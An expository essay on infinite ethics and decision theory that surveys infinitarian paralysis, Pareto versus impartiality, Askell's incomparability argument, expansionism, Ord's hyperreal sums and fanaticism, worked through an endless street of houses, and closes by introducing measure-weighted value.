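# Infinite sums, measure-weighted value and fanaticism

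## What is being added up, and where infinity enters

Infinite ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with worlds containing infinitely many people, moments or places that matter morally. It shares its central difficulty with decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. Many theories in both fields rank options by adding up the good and bad in each possible outcome, then averaging those totals, weighted by probability. This method always gives an answer when there are finitely many things to add. In an infinite universe, the totals may no longer distinguish a good world from a bad one. And if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, a tiny chance of something enormous can outweigh any certain benefit, a verdict that philosophers call fanatical. One family of responses keeps the unlimited sum and tries to repair it. Another gives each place in the world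 a weight, with the weights adding to one, so that the total stays finite as long as there is a limit to the value any single place can hold.

### Outcomes, locations and totals

An outcome, or world, is a complete description of everything of value that happens if things turn out one way. Philosophers use the deliberately vague word "location" for whatever carries a piece of that value. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) let a location be a person, a stage of a person's life, a position in space and time, or something else, provided that things of that type can appear in more than one outcome.

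Each location, such as a person, gets a number for the value found there. Suppose one world contains two people, Ann at 5 and Ben at 3, for a total of 8. Another contains Ann at 4, Ben at 3, and a third person, Cara, at 2, for a total of 9. A theory that compares worlds by their totals ranks the second higher, even though Ann is worse off in it. This comparison counts Cara's absence from the first world as a zero. It also treats people alike, so the first world's total would still be 8 if Ann and Ben swapped values. Finally, it requires that differences between the numbers can be compared in size, so that Ann's loss of 1 is half as large as the 2 that Cara's life adds.

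In a finite world, it mostly doesn't matter whether days or people are treated as the locations of value, because adding up how each person fares on each day gives the same total in either order. *On infinite ethics* (Carlsmith 2022) adapts an older example to show how this fails in an infinite world. An endless line of immortal people all start out happy, at +1. On day 1 the first person becomes sad, at −1, and stays sad forever; on day 2 the second person does, and so on. On any given day, only finitely many people are sad and infinitely many are happy. Yet each person is happy for at most finitely many days and then sad forever. The world therefore looks wonderful if the locations are days, but dreadful if they are people.

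Carlsmith favours persons as the locations of value: he would rather live in the reversed world, where everyone starts sad and ends up happy for good. The question is still open, since Tarsney and Wilkinson cite both Amanda Askell's defence of persons and Wilkinson's own arguments for positions in space and time. Anyone who proposes a rule for infinite worlds therefore has to state what the locations are, or the rule's verdicts will mean little.

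### Prospects and expected value

People rarely know which outcome their choice will bring about. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and its expected value is the sum of the outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability:

EV(P) = Σ P(O) × Tot(O)

Here P(O) is the probability that prospect P gives to outcome O, and Tot(O) is the total value in O. A fair coin toss between a world worth 8 and a world worth 2 has an expected value of ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5. Someone who ranks prospects by expected value prefers the toss to a guaranteed world worth 4 and prefers a guaranteed world worth 6 to the toss. Tarsney and Wilkinson use "risk-neutral totalism" for the view on which prospects are ranked by expected total value, with all locations counted equally. They state it only for cases where the totals and expectations are finite.

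Choosing between risky options takes more than a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Meacham takes up this point from Nick Bostrom and Frank Arntzenius. Suppose you can have a middling outcome for certain, or an even chance of the best or the worst. If the three outcomes are worth 100, 10 and 9, the gamble has an expected value of 54.5 and easily beats the sure 10. If they are worth 11, 10 and −100, their order is the same, but the gamble's expected value is −44.5, worse than the sure 10. So a method that could only rank infinite worlds would still leave people unable to choose between risky options.

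### Scales with and without a ceiling

A scale of value is unbounded if, for every outcome, some possible outcome is better by any given amount. The total view uses a scale of this sort. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes it as the view that an outcome's value rises in proportion to the sum of value in all the lives it contains. If a happy life is worth 1, then adding a million such lives improves a world by a million. A view that ranks worlds by average welfare is also unbounded, because a single blissful life can raise the average by any amount if it is long enough.

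Value can be unbounded even if every possible amount of it is finite, just as every whole number is finite but there is no largest one. Problems that come from unbounded value can therefore arise even for someone who is certain that the universe is finite.

A bounded scale has a ceiling and a floor that no outcome can pass. The usual way to get one is to convert value into utility with a function that flattens out, such as u(v) = v / (100 + |v|), where |v| is the absolute value of v. A value of 100 becomes a utility of 0.5, 900 becomes 0.9 and 9,900 becomes 0.99. Utility never reaches 1 or −1. Suppose the choice is between a sure 100 and a one-in-ten chance of 9,900, with nothing otherwise. The gamble has a higher expected value, 990 against 100, but a lower expected utility, 0.099 against 0.5. The bounded scale therefore reverses the ranking even though every value in the example is finite.

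With an unbounded scale in place, fanaticism can be given an exact form. In Wilkinson's definition, it is the claim that for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and for any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that the risky prospect below is better than the safe one:

- Risky: value V with probability ε, and value 0 otherwise.
- Safe: value v for certain.

The order matters because V is chosen after ε and v, so it can be as large as they require. For someone who maximises expected value on an unbounded scale, any V greater than v/ε is enough. They would prefer a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than a billion lives to saving a thousand for certain. Only the differences between the outcomes count, so the 0 need not stand for an empty world. Every outcome in the comparison might already contain an enormous number of happy lives. Pascal's mugging, in which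 a stranger asks for your money and promises an astronomical reward, illustrates the definition.

### Three sources of infinity

Meacham lists four ways infinity causes problems for people who maximise expected utility. One comes from having infinitely many options. If you can pick any whole number and receive that much utility, no pick is best. The other three concern the value of outcomes and prospects, and are easy to confuse with one another.

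**Infinitely many locations in one outcome.** Suppose there are infinitely many people, each at 1, and we can raise one of them to 2 by giving that person some chocolate. Each person has only a finite amount of value, but the total seems infinite with or without the chocolate. Adding therefore appears to make the gift pointless, which Meacham thinks is wrong. The question is how to compare worlds when their ordinary totals fail, and whether to repair the sum or weight its parts.

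**Infinitely many finite outcomes in one prospect.** In the St Petersburg game, somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. Each possible prize is finite, but the expected value is infinite, even if the world contains only two people. This requires utility to be unbounded, because if no outcome can have a utility above 1, no gamble can have an expected utility above 1. Such games raise the questions of how to rank gambles that have no finite expected value and whether their existence justifies a ceiling on value.

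**One outcome counted as infinitely good.** Meacham's example has three people, with you at 10, Sad Susie at 1 and Happy Hannah at infinity. Giving Susie chocolate would take her to 2 and leave the total at infinity. Risk makes the problem worse, because any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinity. Carlsmith imagines a red button with an absurdly small chance of creating a utopia that lasts forever, and a blue one that guarantees a finite utopia lasting trillions of years. Anyone who assigns the endless utopia infinite value and maximises expected value presses red, even if the chance turns out to be smaller again by the same absurd factor. This raises the question of how far remote possibilities should govern choice. It is a more extreme version of the problem in Wilkinson's definition, where V is finite and halving the probability makes some difference to how large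 V has to be.

The confusion usually begins when someone adds up infinitely many modest values, writes the total as "∞", and then treats the world as though it contained one infinite good. This discards information about the value at each location. Tarsney and Wilkinson compare a world where every location has value 1 with a world where the same locations all have value 2. Both totals are infinite, but nearly everyone would agree that the second world is better, since every location has a higher value.

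There is also a case for treating some of these problems together. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, groups gambles, unending streams of benefits and infinite populations because in each of them the sum of infinitely many finite parts diverges. He complains that this difficulty has driven many theorists to bound utility or discount later benefits, and that both moves change how we rank finite alternatives. Tarsney and Wilkinson also see the parallel, but they deal only with infinite outcomes, not infinite gambles. The problems may well share their mathematics, but a remedy for one does not always work for another. Bounding utility gives the St Petersburg game a finite expected utility, but a function that converts value into utility needs a value as input, and an infinite population may not have a total value.

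### Why people take an infinite universe seriously

Cosmologists have not settled whether the universe is infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson, relying on work by Knobe and colleagues and by Carroll, give two reasons to think it might be. The first is inflation, a theory they describe as influential but still disputed. It holds that the early universe expanded extremely rapidly in a short burst, and they say it implies a future with infinitely many locations of value. The second is that, on at least some versions of the dominant cosmological model, the universe goes on forever in a state where random fluctuations can occasionally produce life. On either picture, they write, anything that happens locally has infinitely many near-perfect duplicates, with probability 1.

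Meacham sets out the argument from time. On many physical theories, each stretch of time brings a tiny but non-zero chance that a sentient being forms in any region of reasonable size. Suppose this chance, p, stays the same and the stretches are independent. The probability that no such being forms in n stretches is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The same reasoning applies to any number of further beings, so endless time makes infinitely many of them almost certain. The argument fails if the chance shrinks too fast as the universe ages.

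Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that the mere possibility of an infinite future already makes the expected total value of every option infinite or undefined. Carlsmith adds that, according to current science, limits such as the speed of light make our causal influence finite. The ordinary situation would then resemble the chocolate case, with a finite change against an infinite background. He also thinks the theory ought to work whatever the facts turn out to be, so that a god choosing between an infinite heaven and an infinite hell would not have to flip a coin.

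### The houses

A simpler comparison than heaven and hell is enough to test the proposals. Worlds A and B each contain an endless street of houses numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each house is one location and has the same resident in both worlds. In A, each successive block of four houses has the values +1, +1, +1, −1. In B, the signs are reversed.

| House | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
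| World A | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | … |
| World B | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | … |

Almost everyone judges A better. *Infinite Ethics* discusses a more lopsided case, and treats it as obvious that an infinite universe is bad if each galaxy has a hundred quadrillion miserable people and one happy person. If the street stopped at house 400, we could rank the two worlds by addition, without a theory. World A would have 300 happy houses and 100 unhappy ones, for a total of +200, and world B would total −200.

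On the endless street, both worlds contain infinitely many houses at +1 and infinitely many at −1, so the ordinary sum gives neither world a definite total. The Pareto principle says that a world is better if it is better at some location and worse at none. It ranks a world of 2s above a world of 1s, but it can't rank A and B, because some houses are better off in A and every fourth house is better off in B. A rule that ranks A above B has to allow gains in infinitely many houses to outweigh losses in infinitely many others.

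One way to do that is with a measure, which assigns a non-negative weight to every location so that the weights add up to one. The measure-weighted value of a world is the sum of the values at its locations, each multiplied by that location's weight. House 1 might have a weight of ½, house 2 a weight of ¼, house 3 a weight of ⅛, and so on. Since every house holds between −1 and +1, the weighted total of either world must also fall between −1 and +1. The weights obey the same arithmetic as probabilities, but a probability expresses how likely a whole outcome is, while a measure divides weight among the locations inside an outcome, even one that is certain to happen. Giving house 1 more weight than house 1,000 needs some justification, whereas the plain sum treats the two alike, despite its problems with infinity.

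## Adding value across an infinite world

The plain sum gives every house equal weight, but on an endless street, an improvement to any one house, like the gift of chocolate, does not change the total. This is because in cardinal arithmetic, the standard arithmetic for the sizes of infinite collections, an infinite quantity plus 1 is the same infinite quantity.

Nick Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* describes a canonically infinite world, in which, for some fixed amount ε above zero, infinitely many things are worth at least ε and infinitely many others are worth −ε or less. Such a world contains infinite good and infinite bad. People can add only a finite amount to either, which leaves both totals unchanged, and subtracting one infinity from the other gives no definite answer anyway. A theory that tells people to maximise total value then has to rate ending world hunger and causing a famine as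 equally good, a result Bostrom calls infinitarian paralysis. The argument applies even if we doubt that our world is canonically infinite, because the mere possibility creates the same problem for expected totals.

Several rival theories share the problem. One person's gain doesn't change the average well-being of infinitely many people. In theories that combine concern for overall well-being with special duties to particular people, only the duties can still guide choices, because no act changes overall well-being. Bostrom thinks that any theory that implies it doesn't matter whether we cause or prevent a holocaust is thereby refuted.

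### Counting only the difference

In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith suggests that a totalist could ask how much value an act adds to the universe instead of how much the universe contains. In a world of infinitely many people at welfare level 1, raising ten of them to 2 adds 10. Tarsney and Wilkinson make this idea precise with a rule they call Sum of Differences. The rule subtracts the value in outcome b from the value in outcome a at each location, then adds up the differences. A location that is missing from an outcome counts as having value 0 there. Outcome a is better if the sum is positive, and the two are equally good if it is zero.

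| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Outcome b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Difference | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | … |

Here the differences add up to 1, so a is better, although both totals are infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson extend the method to risky choices. In one of their examples, two gambles offer the same chances of the same values at all but three of infinitely many locations. The expected value at those three locations totals 3 under one gamble and 2 under the other, so the first is better. They report that almost every proposal for extending totals to infinite worlds agrees with Sum of Differences.

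This avoids paralysis wherever two options differ at finitely many locations. When they differ at infinitely many, it can rank them only if the differences add up to the same result in every order. The differences between world A and world B on the street of houses are +2, +2, +2, −2, and so on. If you add them in street order, the sum grows without limit. If you take one +2, then two −2s, then the next +2 and the next two −2s, you still reach every house exactly once, but the sum falls without limit. Sum of Differences therefore can't rank A and B. Carlsmith gives a similar case for a single world, with infinitely many people at +2 and infinitely many at −1. Adding them in the pattern +2, −1, −1 makes the total oscillate between 0 and 2 forever. Alternating them sends it to infinity, and taking three −1s for every +2 sends it to minus infinity.

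We may face choices like that between A and B even though current physics suggests that our acts have only finite effects. Bostrom considers a rule that judges acts only by what they cause, but objects that the physics could be wrong, and that any probability above zero of affecting infinitely many locations can leave the expected change undefined. Carlsmith adds a reason that needs no new physics. Evidential decision theory rates an act by the outcomes it would be evidence for. If the universe contains infinitely many people very much like you who face the same choice about whether to donate, your donation is strong evidence that they all donate, so the difference between giving and not giving involves infinitely many lives.

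### Why Pareto and full impartiality conflict

For choices of that kind, we need principles that can compare infinite worlds. Two that seem safe, the Pareto principle and full impartiality, never conflict in a finite world but contradict each other in an infinite one. Under full impartiality, two worlds are equally good if you can pair their people one to one so that both members of every pair have the same value.

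Suppose one person stands at each integer. Everyone from 0 upward has value 1, and everyone below 0 has value 0. The value of the person at −1 then rises from 0 to 1.

| Person | … | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| After | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

The change benefits one person and harms nobody, so by Pareto the world after it is better. We can also pair each person n in the world before with person n − 1 in the world after, matching everyone exactly once. The people from 0 upward before the change pair with the people from −1 upward after it, and both groups have value 1. The people below 0 before the change pair with the people below −1 after it, and both groups have value 0. The second world is the first shifted by one place, so by full impartiality the two are equally good. No world can be both better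 than another and equally good, so we must give up one of the principles.

*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) traces the conflict in this example to a general fact: whenever infinitely many people are well off and infinitely many are not, some rearrangement moves the well-off group into only part of the places it held before. The conflict can also involve much more than one person's gain. Carlsmith adapts a case in which the person at each whole number i has value i. Adding a million to everyone's value only shifts this distribution along the line, so under full impartiality it makes the world no better.

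Carlsmith has the impression that most people give up full impartiality, because Pareto is such a weak requirement, though he also finds full impartiality appealing. In the same case, where everybody is raised by 1, a third world could have the same spread of values but completely different people. It seems just as good as the world before the increase and just as good as the world after it, because it shouldn't matter who the people are. But by Pareto, the world after the increase is better than the world before it.

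The houses give a further reason to reject full impartiality. In world A, three in four residents are at +1 and the rest are at −1, while in world B the proportions are reversed. Both worlds have infinitely many residents at each level, so each resident of A can be paired with a different resident of B at the same level, with no one left over. Full impartiality therefore implies that A is no better than B. Anyone who ranks A above B must reject it, whatever they think of Pareto.

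The 2024 paper proposes a weaker standard of fairness called permutation invariance. If one world is at least as good as another, it must remain so after the same rearrangement of people in both. Pareto meets this standard because a gain counts the same whoever receives it, but it does not rank all worlds with the same distribution as equally good.

### What finite swaps allow

Another way to weaken impartiality is to require it only for swaps that involve finitely many people. If Ann and Ben exchange values, or a million people do, the world stays equally good. The shift in the last example moved infinitely many people, so it no longer causes a contradiction. A simple rule satisfies both Pareto and this finite impartiality. It ranks one street above another if you can rearrange finitely many houses in the first so that it is better than the second at some house and worse at none. But the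 rule leaves a great many pairs unranked, including A and B.

Economists have studied whether anything more complete is possible, usually with an endless line of generations in place of houses. They had long known that no continuous welfare function could satisfy both Pareto and finite impartiality. Continuous means roughly that tiny changes in the values change the result only a tiny amount. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, showed that even without continuity, no function can respect both principles while giving each street a real number, with higher numbers for better streets.

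The reason is that the real line doesn't have enough room. Let every house have value 0 or 1, and suppose there were such a function W. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order and attach the nth fraction to house n. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let S(r) be the street where a house has value 1 if its fraction is below r, and 0 otherwise. Let S⁺(r) be the same street with one of its 0s raised to 1. By Pareto, W gives S⁺(r) a higher number than S(r), which leaves a gap between the two numbers.

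For any number s larger than r, S(s) has a 1 in every house where S(r) does and in infinitely many others, because infinitely many fractions lie between r and s. If the additional 1 in S⁺(r) isn't in one of those other houses, a single swap can put it there without changing W. S(s) is then better at infinitely many houses and worse at none, so it has a higher number than S⁺(r). The gap for r therefore lies wholly below the gap for s. Each gap contains a fraction, and because the gaps don't overlap, these fractions are all different. But there are more real numbers r than fractions, so W cannot exist.

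This rules out the most natural repair of the sum, which is to give every infinite world an ordinary number that responds to each person and treats them alike. Weights that add up to one give every street of houses an ordinary number, but only by breaking finite impartiality, since moving a gain from house 1 to house 1,000 lowers the total.

Perhaps a ranking without numbers would be enough. In 1980 the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that complete rankings satisfying both principles exist. He started from the simple rule above and used a theorem that any partial ranking of this kind can be extended to a complete one. The theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which asserts that you can make infinitely many selections at once even without a rule for making them. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that proving such rankings exist requires an assumption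 of this sort.

His central argument is easiest to follow when a separate fair coin toss sets each house on two streets to 0 or 1. It assumes that the ranking is measurable, meaning regular enough for "the first street is better" to have a probability. Finite swaps never affect the ranking, and by the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, an event that finite swaps never affect has a probability of 0 or 1. Both streets come from the same process, so "the first is better" and "the second is better" are equally likely. They can't both be certain, so both have probability 0, and the two streets almost certainly tie.

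Some fixed street therefore ties with almost every random one. Take a random street and change only its first house, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The altered street is just as random, so it almost certainly ties with the fixed street too, and therefore with the original. But by Pareto, one of the original and altered streets is better than the other, so no complete ranking that satisfies both principles can be measurable.

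Zame concluded that the axioms behind almost all of economics and classical analysis, which include only a weak form of the axiom of choice, are not enough to prove or disprove that such a ranking exists. Zame also concluded that, even with the full axiom, nobody can define a particular ranking in the language of set theory and prove that it satisfies both principles. Luc Lauwers and Ram Sewak Dubey reached similar results by a different method. As Ord summarizes, any ranking that satisfies the two principles is either incomplete or dependent on the axiom of choice.

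Greinecker and Nielsen proved that a complete ranking of endless streets can satisfy both principles and leave almost no ties. Their paper, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, corrects Zame's paper of the same title, which had mistakenly claimed that every such ranking leaves almost all pairs of streets without a strict winner. They also checked that the error does not affect Zame's other theorems. Even so, nobody could write out such a ranking as a rule and follow it.

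### The case for incomparability

The natural response is to accept an incomplete ranking and hope that it still covers the comparisons we care about. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, argues that it will cover surprisingly few of them. She takes people as the locations of value and starts from four assumptions:

- Pareto holds for people.
- "At least as good as" is transitive: if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
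- Given any pair of worlds, there is another pair that matches it in every qualitative respect but has the people in different positions.
- If one world is at least as good as another, the same holds in any pair that is a qualitative duplicate of theirs. It doesn't matter which particular people occupy which positions.

Her method applies directly to the houses. Suppose A is at least as good as B. We keep both streets as they are but rearrange the residents in the same way in both worlds. The people from houses 8, 16, 24 and so on move into all the houses that are happy in A, and everyone else moves into the houses that are unhappy in A, which are 4, 8, 12 and so on. Each group has infinitely many people and infinitely many houses, so everybody fits. We call the new worlds A* and B*. The table lists people by the number of their original house.

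| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | … |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | … |
| A* | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | … |
| B* | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | … |

Suppose A is at least as good as B. Then A* must be at least as good as B*, because A* and B* differ from A and B only in who lives where. But B is better than A* by Pareto, because persons 4, 12, 20 and so on are better off in B and nobody is worse off. B* is better than A for the same reason. So A is at least as good as B, which is better than A*, which is at least as good as B*, which is better than A. By transitivity, A would have to be better than itself, which is impossible, so A is not at least as good as B. A similar rearrangement shows that B is not at least as good as A, so the two are incomparable.

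Askell proves that incomparability is very widespread, even between worlds that share only some people or none. In the basic case, infinitely many people are better off in one world and infinitely many are better off in the other. A world where everyone has welfare 2 is still better than one where the same people all have welfare 1. She regards giving up any of the four assumptions as highly undesirable and accepts the incomparability, although she admits that it creates serious puzzles about which acts are permissible.

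That is hard to accept, because the judgement that a street where three in four people are happy is better than one where three in four are unhappy seems at least as secure as the assumption that people's positions can never matter. But the argument shows that anyone who ranks A above B and keeps transitivity has to reject Pareto for people, hold that it matters which particular people live where, or deny that people could have been arranged differently.

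### Comparing totals over growing regions

Expansionists reject Pareto for people and let the layout of a world help determine how good it is. The approach goes back to Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, whose principles *Infinite Ethics* restates. It compares two worlds by starting with any bounded region of space and time and expanding it. One world is better if the region eventually reaches a size beyond which it always contains more value in that world than in the other, however it expands further.

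The street of houses has a beginning, so the simplest version is to walk along it and keep a running total.

| Houses counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total in A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | … |
| Total in B | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −4 | … |

A is ahead from the first house and its lead grows without limit, so A is better. Economists call this version the overtaking criterion. The result doesn't depend on starting at house 1, because any unbroken stretch of three or more houses has a higher total in A.

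The more general version also handles worlds with no beginning. Bostrom imagines an immortal who has always existed. In one world, the value of this person's days alternates between 3 and 2, and in another, between 4 and 0. We can't compare running totals, because in both worlds an infinite amount of value comes before every day. But any unbroken stretch of four days or longer contains more value in the world of 3s and 2s, so that world is better.

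Both versions need locations with a natural arrangement, such as houses on a street or days in a calendar, and people don't have one. If you numbered the residents yourself, your numbering would decide the outcome. For example, you could list one person who is happy in A, then three who are unhappy in A, and repeat the pattern. This list would include every resident exactly once, and B would rank above A. Expansionists avoid this arbitrariness by treating positions in space and time as the locations of value.

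People's positions therefore affect how good a world is, even when nobody's life goes any better or worse. Bostrom illustrates this with a hotel that has infinitely many rooms. In one arrangement, two of every three rooms have a happy guest. The same guests, each as happy as before, can swap rooms so that only one room in three has a happy guest, with every room still occupied. The second arrangement is worse under the expansionist principle. Bostrom finds this hard to square with classical utilitarianism, which gives no importance in itself to where people live. But he allows that it might be a tolerable concession, because the effect arises only when infinitely many people move.

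A second example is harder to accept. Suppose each house on the street has one resident at value 1. In another world, the same people are all at value 2 but live further apart. The person from house 1 is in house 4, the person from house 2 is in house 8, and so on, and the houses in between are empty. The first 100 houses have a total value of 100 on the crowded street and 50 on the sparse one, and the gap grows as more houses are counted. The expansionist therefore has to call the crowded street better, even though every person has twice as much value on the sparse one.

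Askell prefers Pareto for people to expansionism, while Wilkinson defends comparing worlds by place. Cases of this kind show the trade-off between the two views. Comparing person by person leaves A and B unranked, and comparing region by region can count a gain for everybody as a loss.

Expansionism also leaves some pairs unranked. One of Bostrom's examples compares a street of 0s with a street that repeats 1, −2, 1. The second street's running total repeats 1, −1, 0, so neither street stays ahead. Another unranked pair is an empty street and a street that is endless in both directions, with everyone to the east at +1 and everyone to the west at −1. You can extend any starting stretch far enough east to make the total positive or far enough west to make it negative. Expansionism requires the same result under every further enlargement, so it doesn't rank the two streets.

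Even where the ranking is clear, it doesn't show how much better one world is than another, which people need to know when they choose between gambles. Real numbers can't supply these amounts, because no real-valued function preserves the overtaking criterion. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007) showed this in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* by extending Basu and Mitra's theorem.

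Comparing gambles directly raises a further difficulty. Tarsney and Wilkinson describe two ways to go beyond their own method. The first finds the difference in expected value at each location and then adds up these differences. The second adds up the differences between outcomes and then takes the expectation. The two agree in finite cases but can conflict in infinite ones, and each offers a guarantee that seems hard to give up. The first guarantees that a gamble is better if it improves the expected value at some location and lowers it at none. The second guarantees that a gamble is better if it leads to a better outcome however things turn out.

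### Sums with infinite numbers

Basu and Mitra's theorem excludes real numbers but not larger number systems. The hyperreal numbers extend the reals with infinitely large numbers and with infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real. They obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so adding 1 to an infinite hyperreal gives a larger number, unlike adding 1 to an infinite cardinal.

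Bostrom sketched a hyperreal theory of value in *Infinite Ethics*, and Ord has since developed a general theory of sums and integrals along the same lines. Ord represents a hyperreal number by an infinite sequence of real numbers. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω. The value of an infinite sum is the number represented by the sequence of its running totals. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, so the sum is ω. The running totals of 2 + 2 + 2 + … are 2, 4, 6, …, so that sum is 2ω.

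Different sequences can represent the same number, just as 1/3 and 9/27 do. Two sequences count as equal if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and one is greater than another if it is greater at a large set of positions. What counts as large depends on a free ultrafilter, a collection of sets of positions that follows these rules:

- Any set that omits only finitely many positions is large.
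- For every set of positions, either it or its complement is large, but not both.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The positions that two large sets have in common also form a large set.

The ultrafilter acts as a tie-breaker. If one sequence is ahead at every position after the hundredth, it is greater under every ultrafilter. If one is ahead at the odd positions and the other at the even ones, the result depends on which set of positions the ultrafilter counts as large. Many ultrafilters satisfy the rules, but nobody can fully specify one, because constructing one requires the axiom of choice.

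The houses show both kinds of result. World A's running total after n houses is n/2 plus a small amount that depends on the remainder when you divide n by 4.

| Remainder | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of A | n/2 | n/2 + ½ | n/2 + 1 | n/2 + 3/2 |

By the rules, exactly one of these four sets of positions is large. World A is therefore worth ω/2 + c and World B is worth −ω/2 − c, where c is 0, ½, 1 or 3/2 depending on the ultrafilter. A is better under every ultrafilter, by at least ω and at most ω + 3.

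Ord considers several ways of dealing with the leftover term, including treating any sum that depends on the ultrafilter as undefined, or picking one ultrafilter and accepting that the choice is arbitrary. He prefers to call a claim determinately true if it holds under all ultrafilters, determinately false if it holds under none, and indeterminate otherwise. For example, it is determinately true that A is better than B, but indeterminate whether A is worth more than ω/2 + 1.

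The choice of ultrafilter can sometimes change a sum by much more than a small term. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … equals ω/2 + ½ if the ultrafilter counts the set of odd positions as large and −ω/2 if it counts the set of even positions as large, so even the sign is indeterminate. Ord suggests that averaging over ultrafilters might remove some of this indeterminacy. If half of them count the odd positions as large, the average is ¼, which is also the value that several older methods for divergent series assign. But he hasn't found a satisfactory way to define the average.

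Hyperreal sums avoid infinitarian paralysis. If the resident of house 4 in world A goes from −1 to +1, every running total from the fourth onwards rises by 2, so the world improves by exactly 2 under every ultrafilter. If a new person with value 1 moves into a spare room in house 7, the world improves by exactly 1. The theory satisfies Pareto because each person's value counts towards the sum. It also satisfies finite impartiality, since exchanging the values of finitely many people leaves the sum unchanged.

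Gambles can be compared too. In an example of Bostrom's, one act guarantees an endless street of 1s with a single 3 in it, worth ω + 2. A second act leads to a street of 1s with probability p, and otherwise to a street of 1s with a single 4. Its expected value is pω + (1 − p)(ω + 3), which simplifies to ω + 3(1 − p), so the second act is better than the first if p is below 1/3.

The order of the houses still matters, however. Rearranging the residents of world A can produce exactly the pattern of world B, which takes the value from about ω/2 to about −ω/2 without changing how well off anybody is. Adding a happy person also doesn't always add value. If a happy person moves into a new house at the front of an endless street of 1s, and every other house moves along by one, the result is another endless street of 1s, still worth ω. Ord finds the same effect in a stream of benefits worth 1, 2,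 3 and so on. Putting an empty period at the start gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is worth ω less. Taking 1 away from every period gives the same stream, and that is worse by Pareto, so any theory that satisfies Pareto has to treat the delay as a loss.

A similar problem arises for the people at the whole numbers. If you count outwards from person 0 in both directions, the original world is worth ω + 1 and the improved world is worth ω + 2. But if you count outwards from person −1 in the improved world, it is worth only ω + 1. Hyperreal sums respect Pareto here only if you start from the same person in both worlds.

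Even with a shared starting point, moving that point can reverse the verdict. Suppose there is a person at every integer, each with a value equal to their number. Counting outwards from the person at +1 gives totals of 1, 3, 5 and so on, or 2ω − 1, which makes the world infinitely good. Counting from −1 instead gives −1, −3, −5 and so on, or −2ω + 1, which makes it infinitely bad.

A calendar might have a natural first day, but space as physicists describe it has no privileged centre. Ord acknowledges that his theory needs a centre and that applying the theory to a physically realistic universe would take substantial further work. He also sees no way to apply it to an infinite set of people without positions, so his method shares expansionism's reliance on places. If a claim counts as true only when it holds under every ultrafilter, his ranking of streams is identical to that of the overtaking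 criterion. The hyperreals also give each world a number, and with it a measure of how much better one world is than another. Choosing a particular ultrafilter would complete the ranking, but only in the arbitrary and unspecifiable way that Zame's theorems lead one to expect.

Value is still unbounded when finer numbers replace "∞". Adding 1 at every house improves any world on the street by ω, and doing so again adds another ω. The theory also allows worlds worth ω² or 2^ω. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of an endless street of 1s is worth ω divided by a trillion, which is more than any finite number, so Ord accepts that his theory is fanatical. He doubts that any solution lies in how we handle infinity, because very large finite values cause similar problems.

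## Weighting places so that the total stays finite

Hyperreal totals count each place equally and grow without limit. Weighting places unequally with a finite measure makes the value of every world an ordinary finite number, provided there is a limit to how good or bad any single place can be.

Write μ(i) for the weight of location i and u(i) for the value there. The measure-weighted value of a world is

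V = Σ μ(i) × u(i), where Σ μ(i) = 1

If the locations form a continuum, such as the points of space, an integral replaces the sum. Suppose each location's value u(i) lies between −M and M. Location i then contributes between −μ(i) × M and μ(i) × M. Because the weights add up to one, V must also lie between −M and M.

The houses can also be counted in any order without changing the total, as long as each house keeps its weight. This is because the absolute values of the terms add up to at most M, and a series whose absolute values have a finite sum has the same total in every order. Gambles are also easier to evaluate, because taking expectations house by house now gives the same answer as taking them outcome by outcome.

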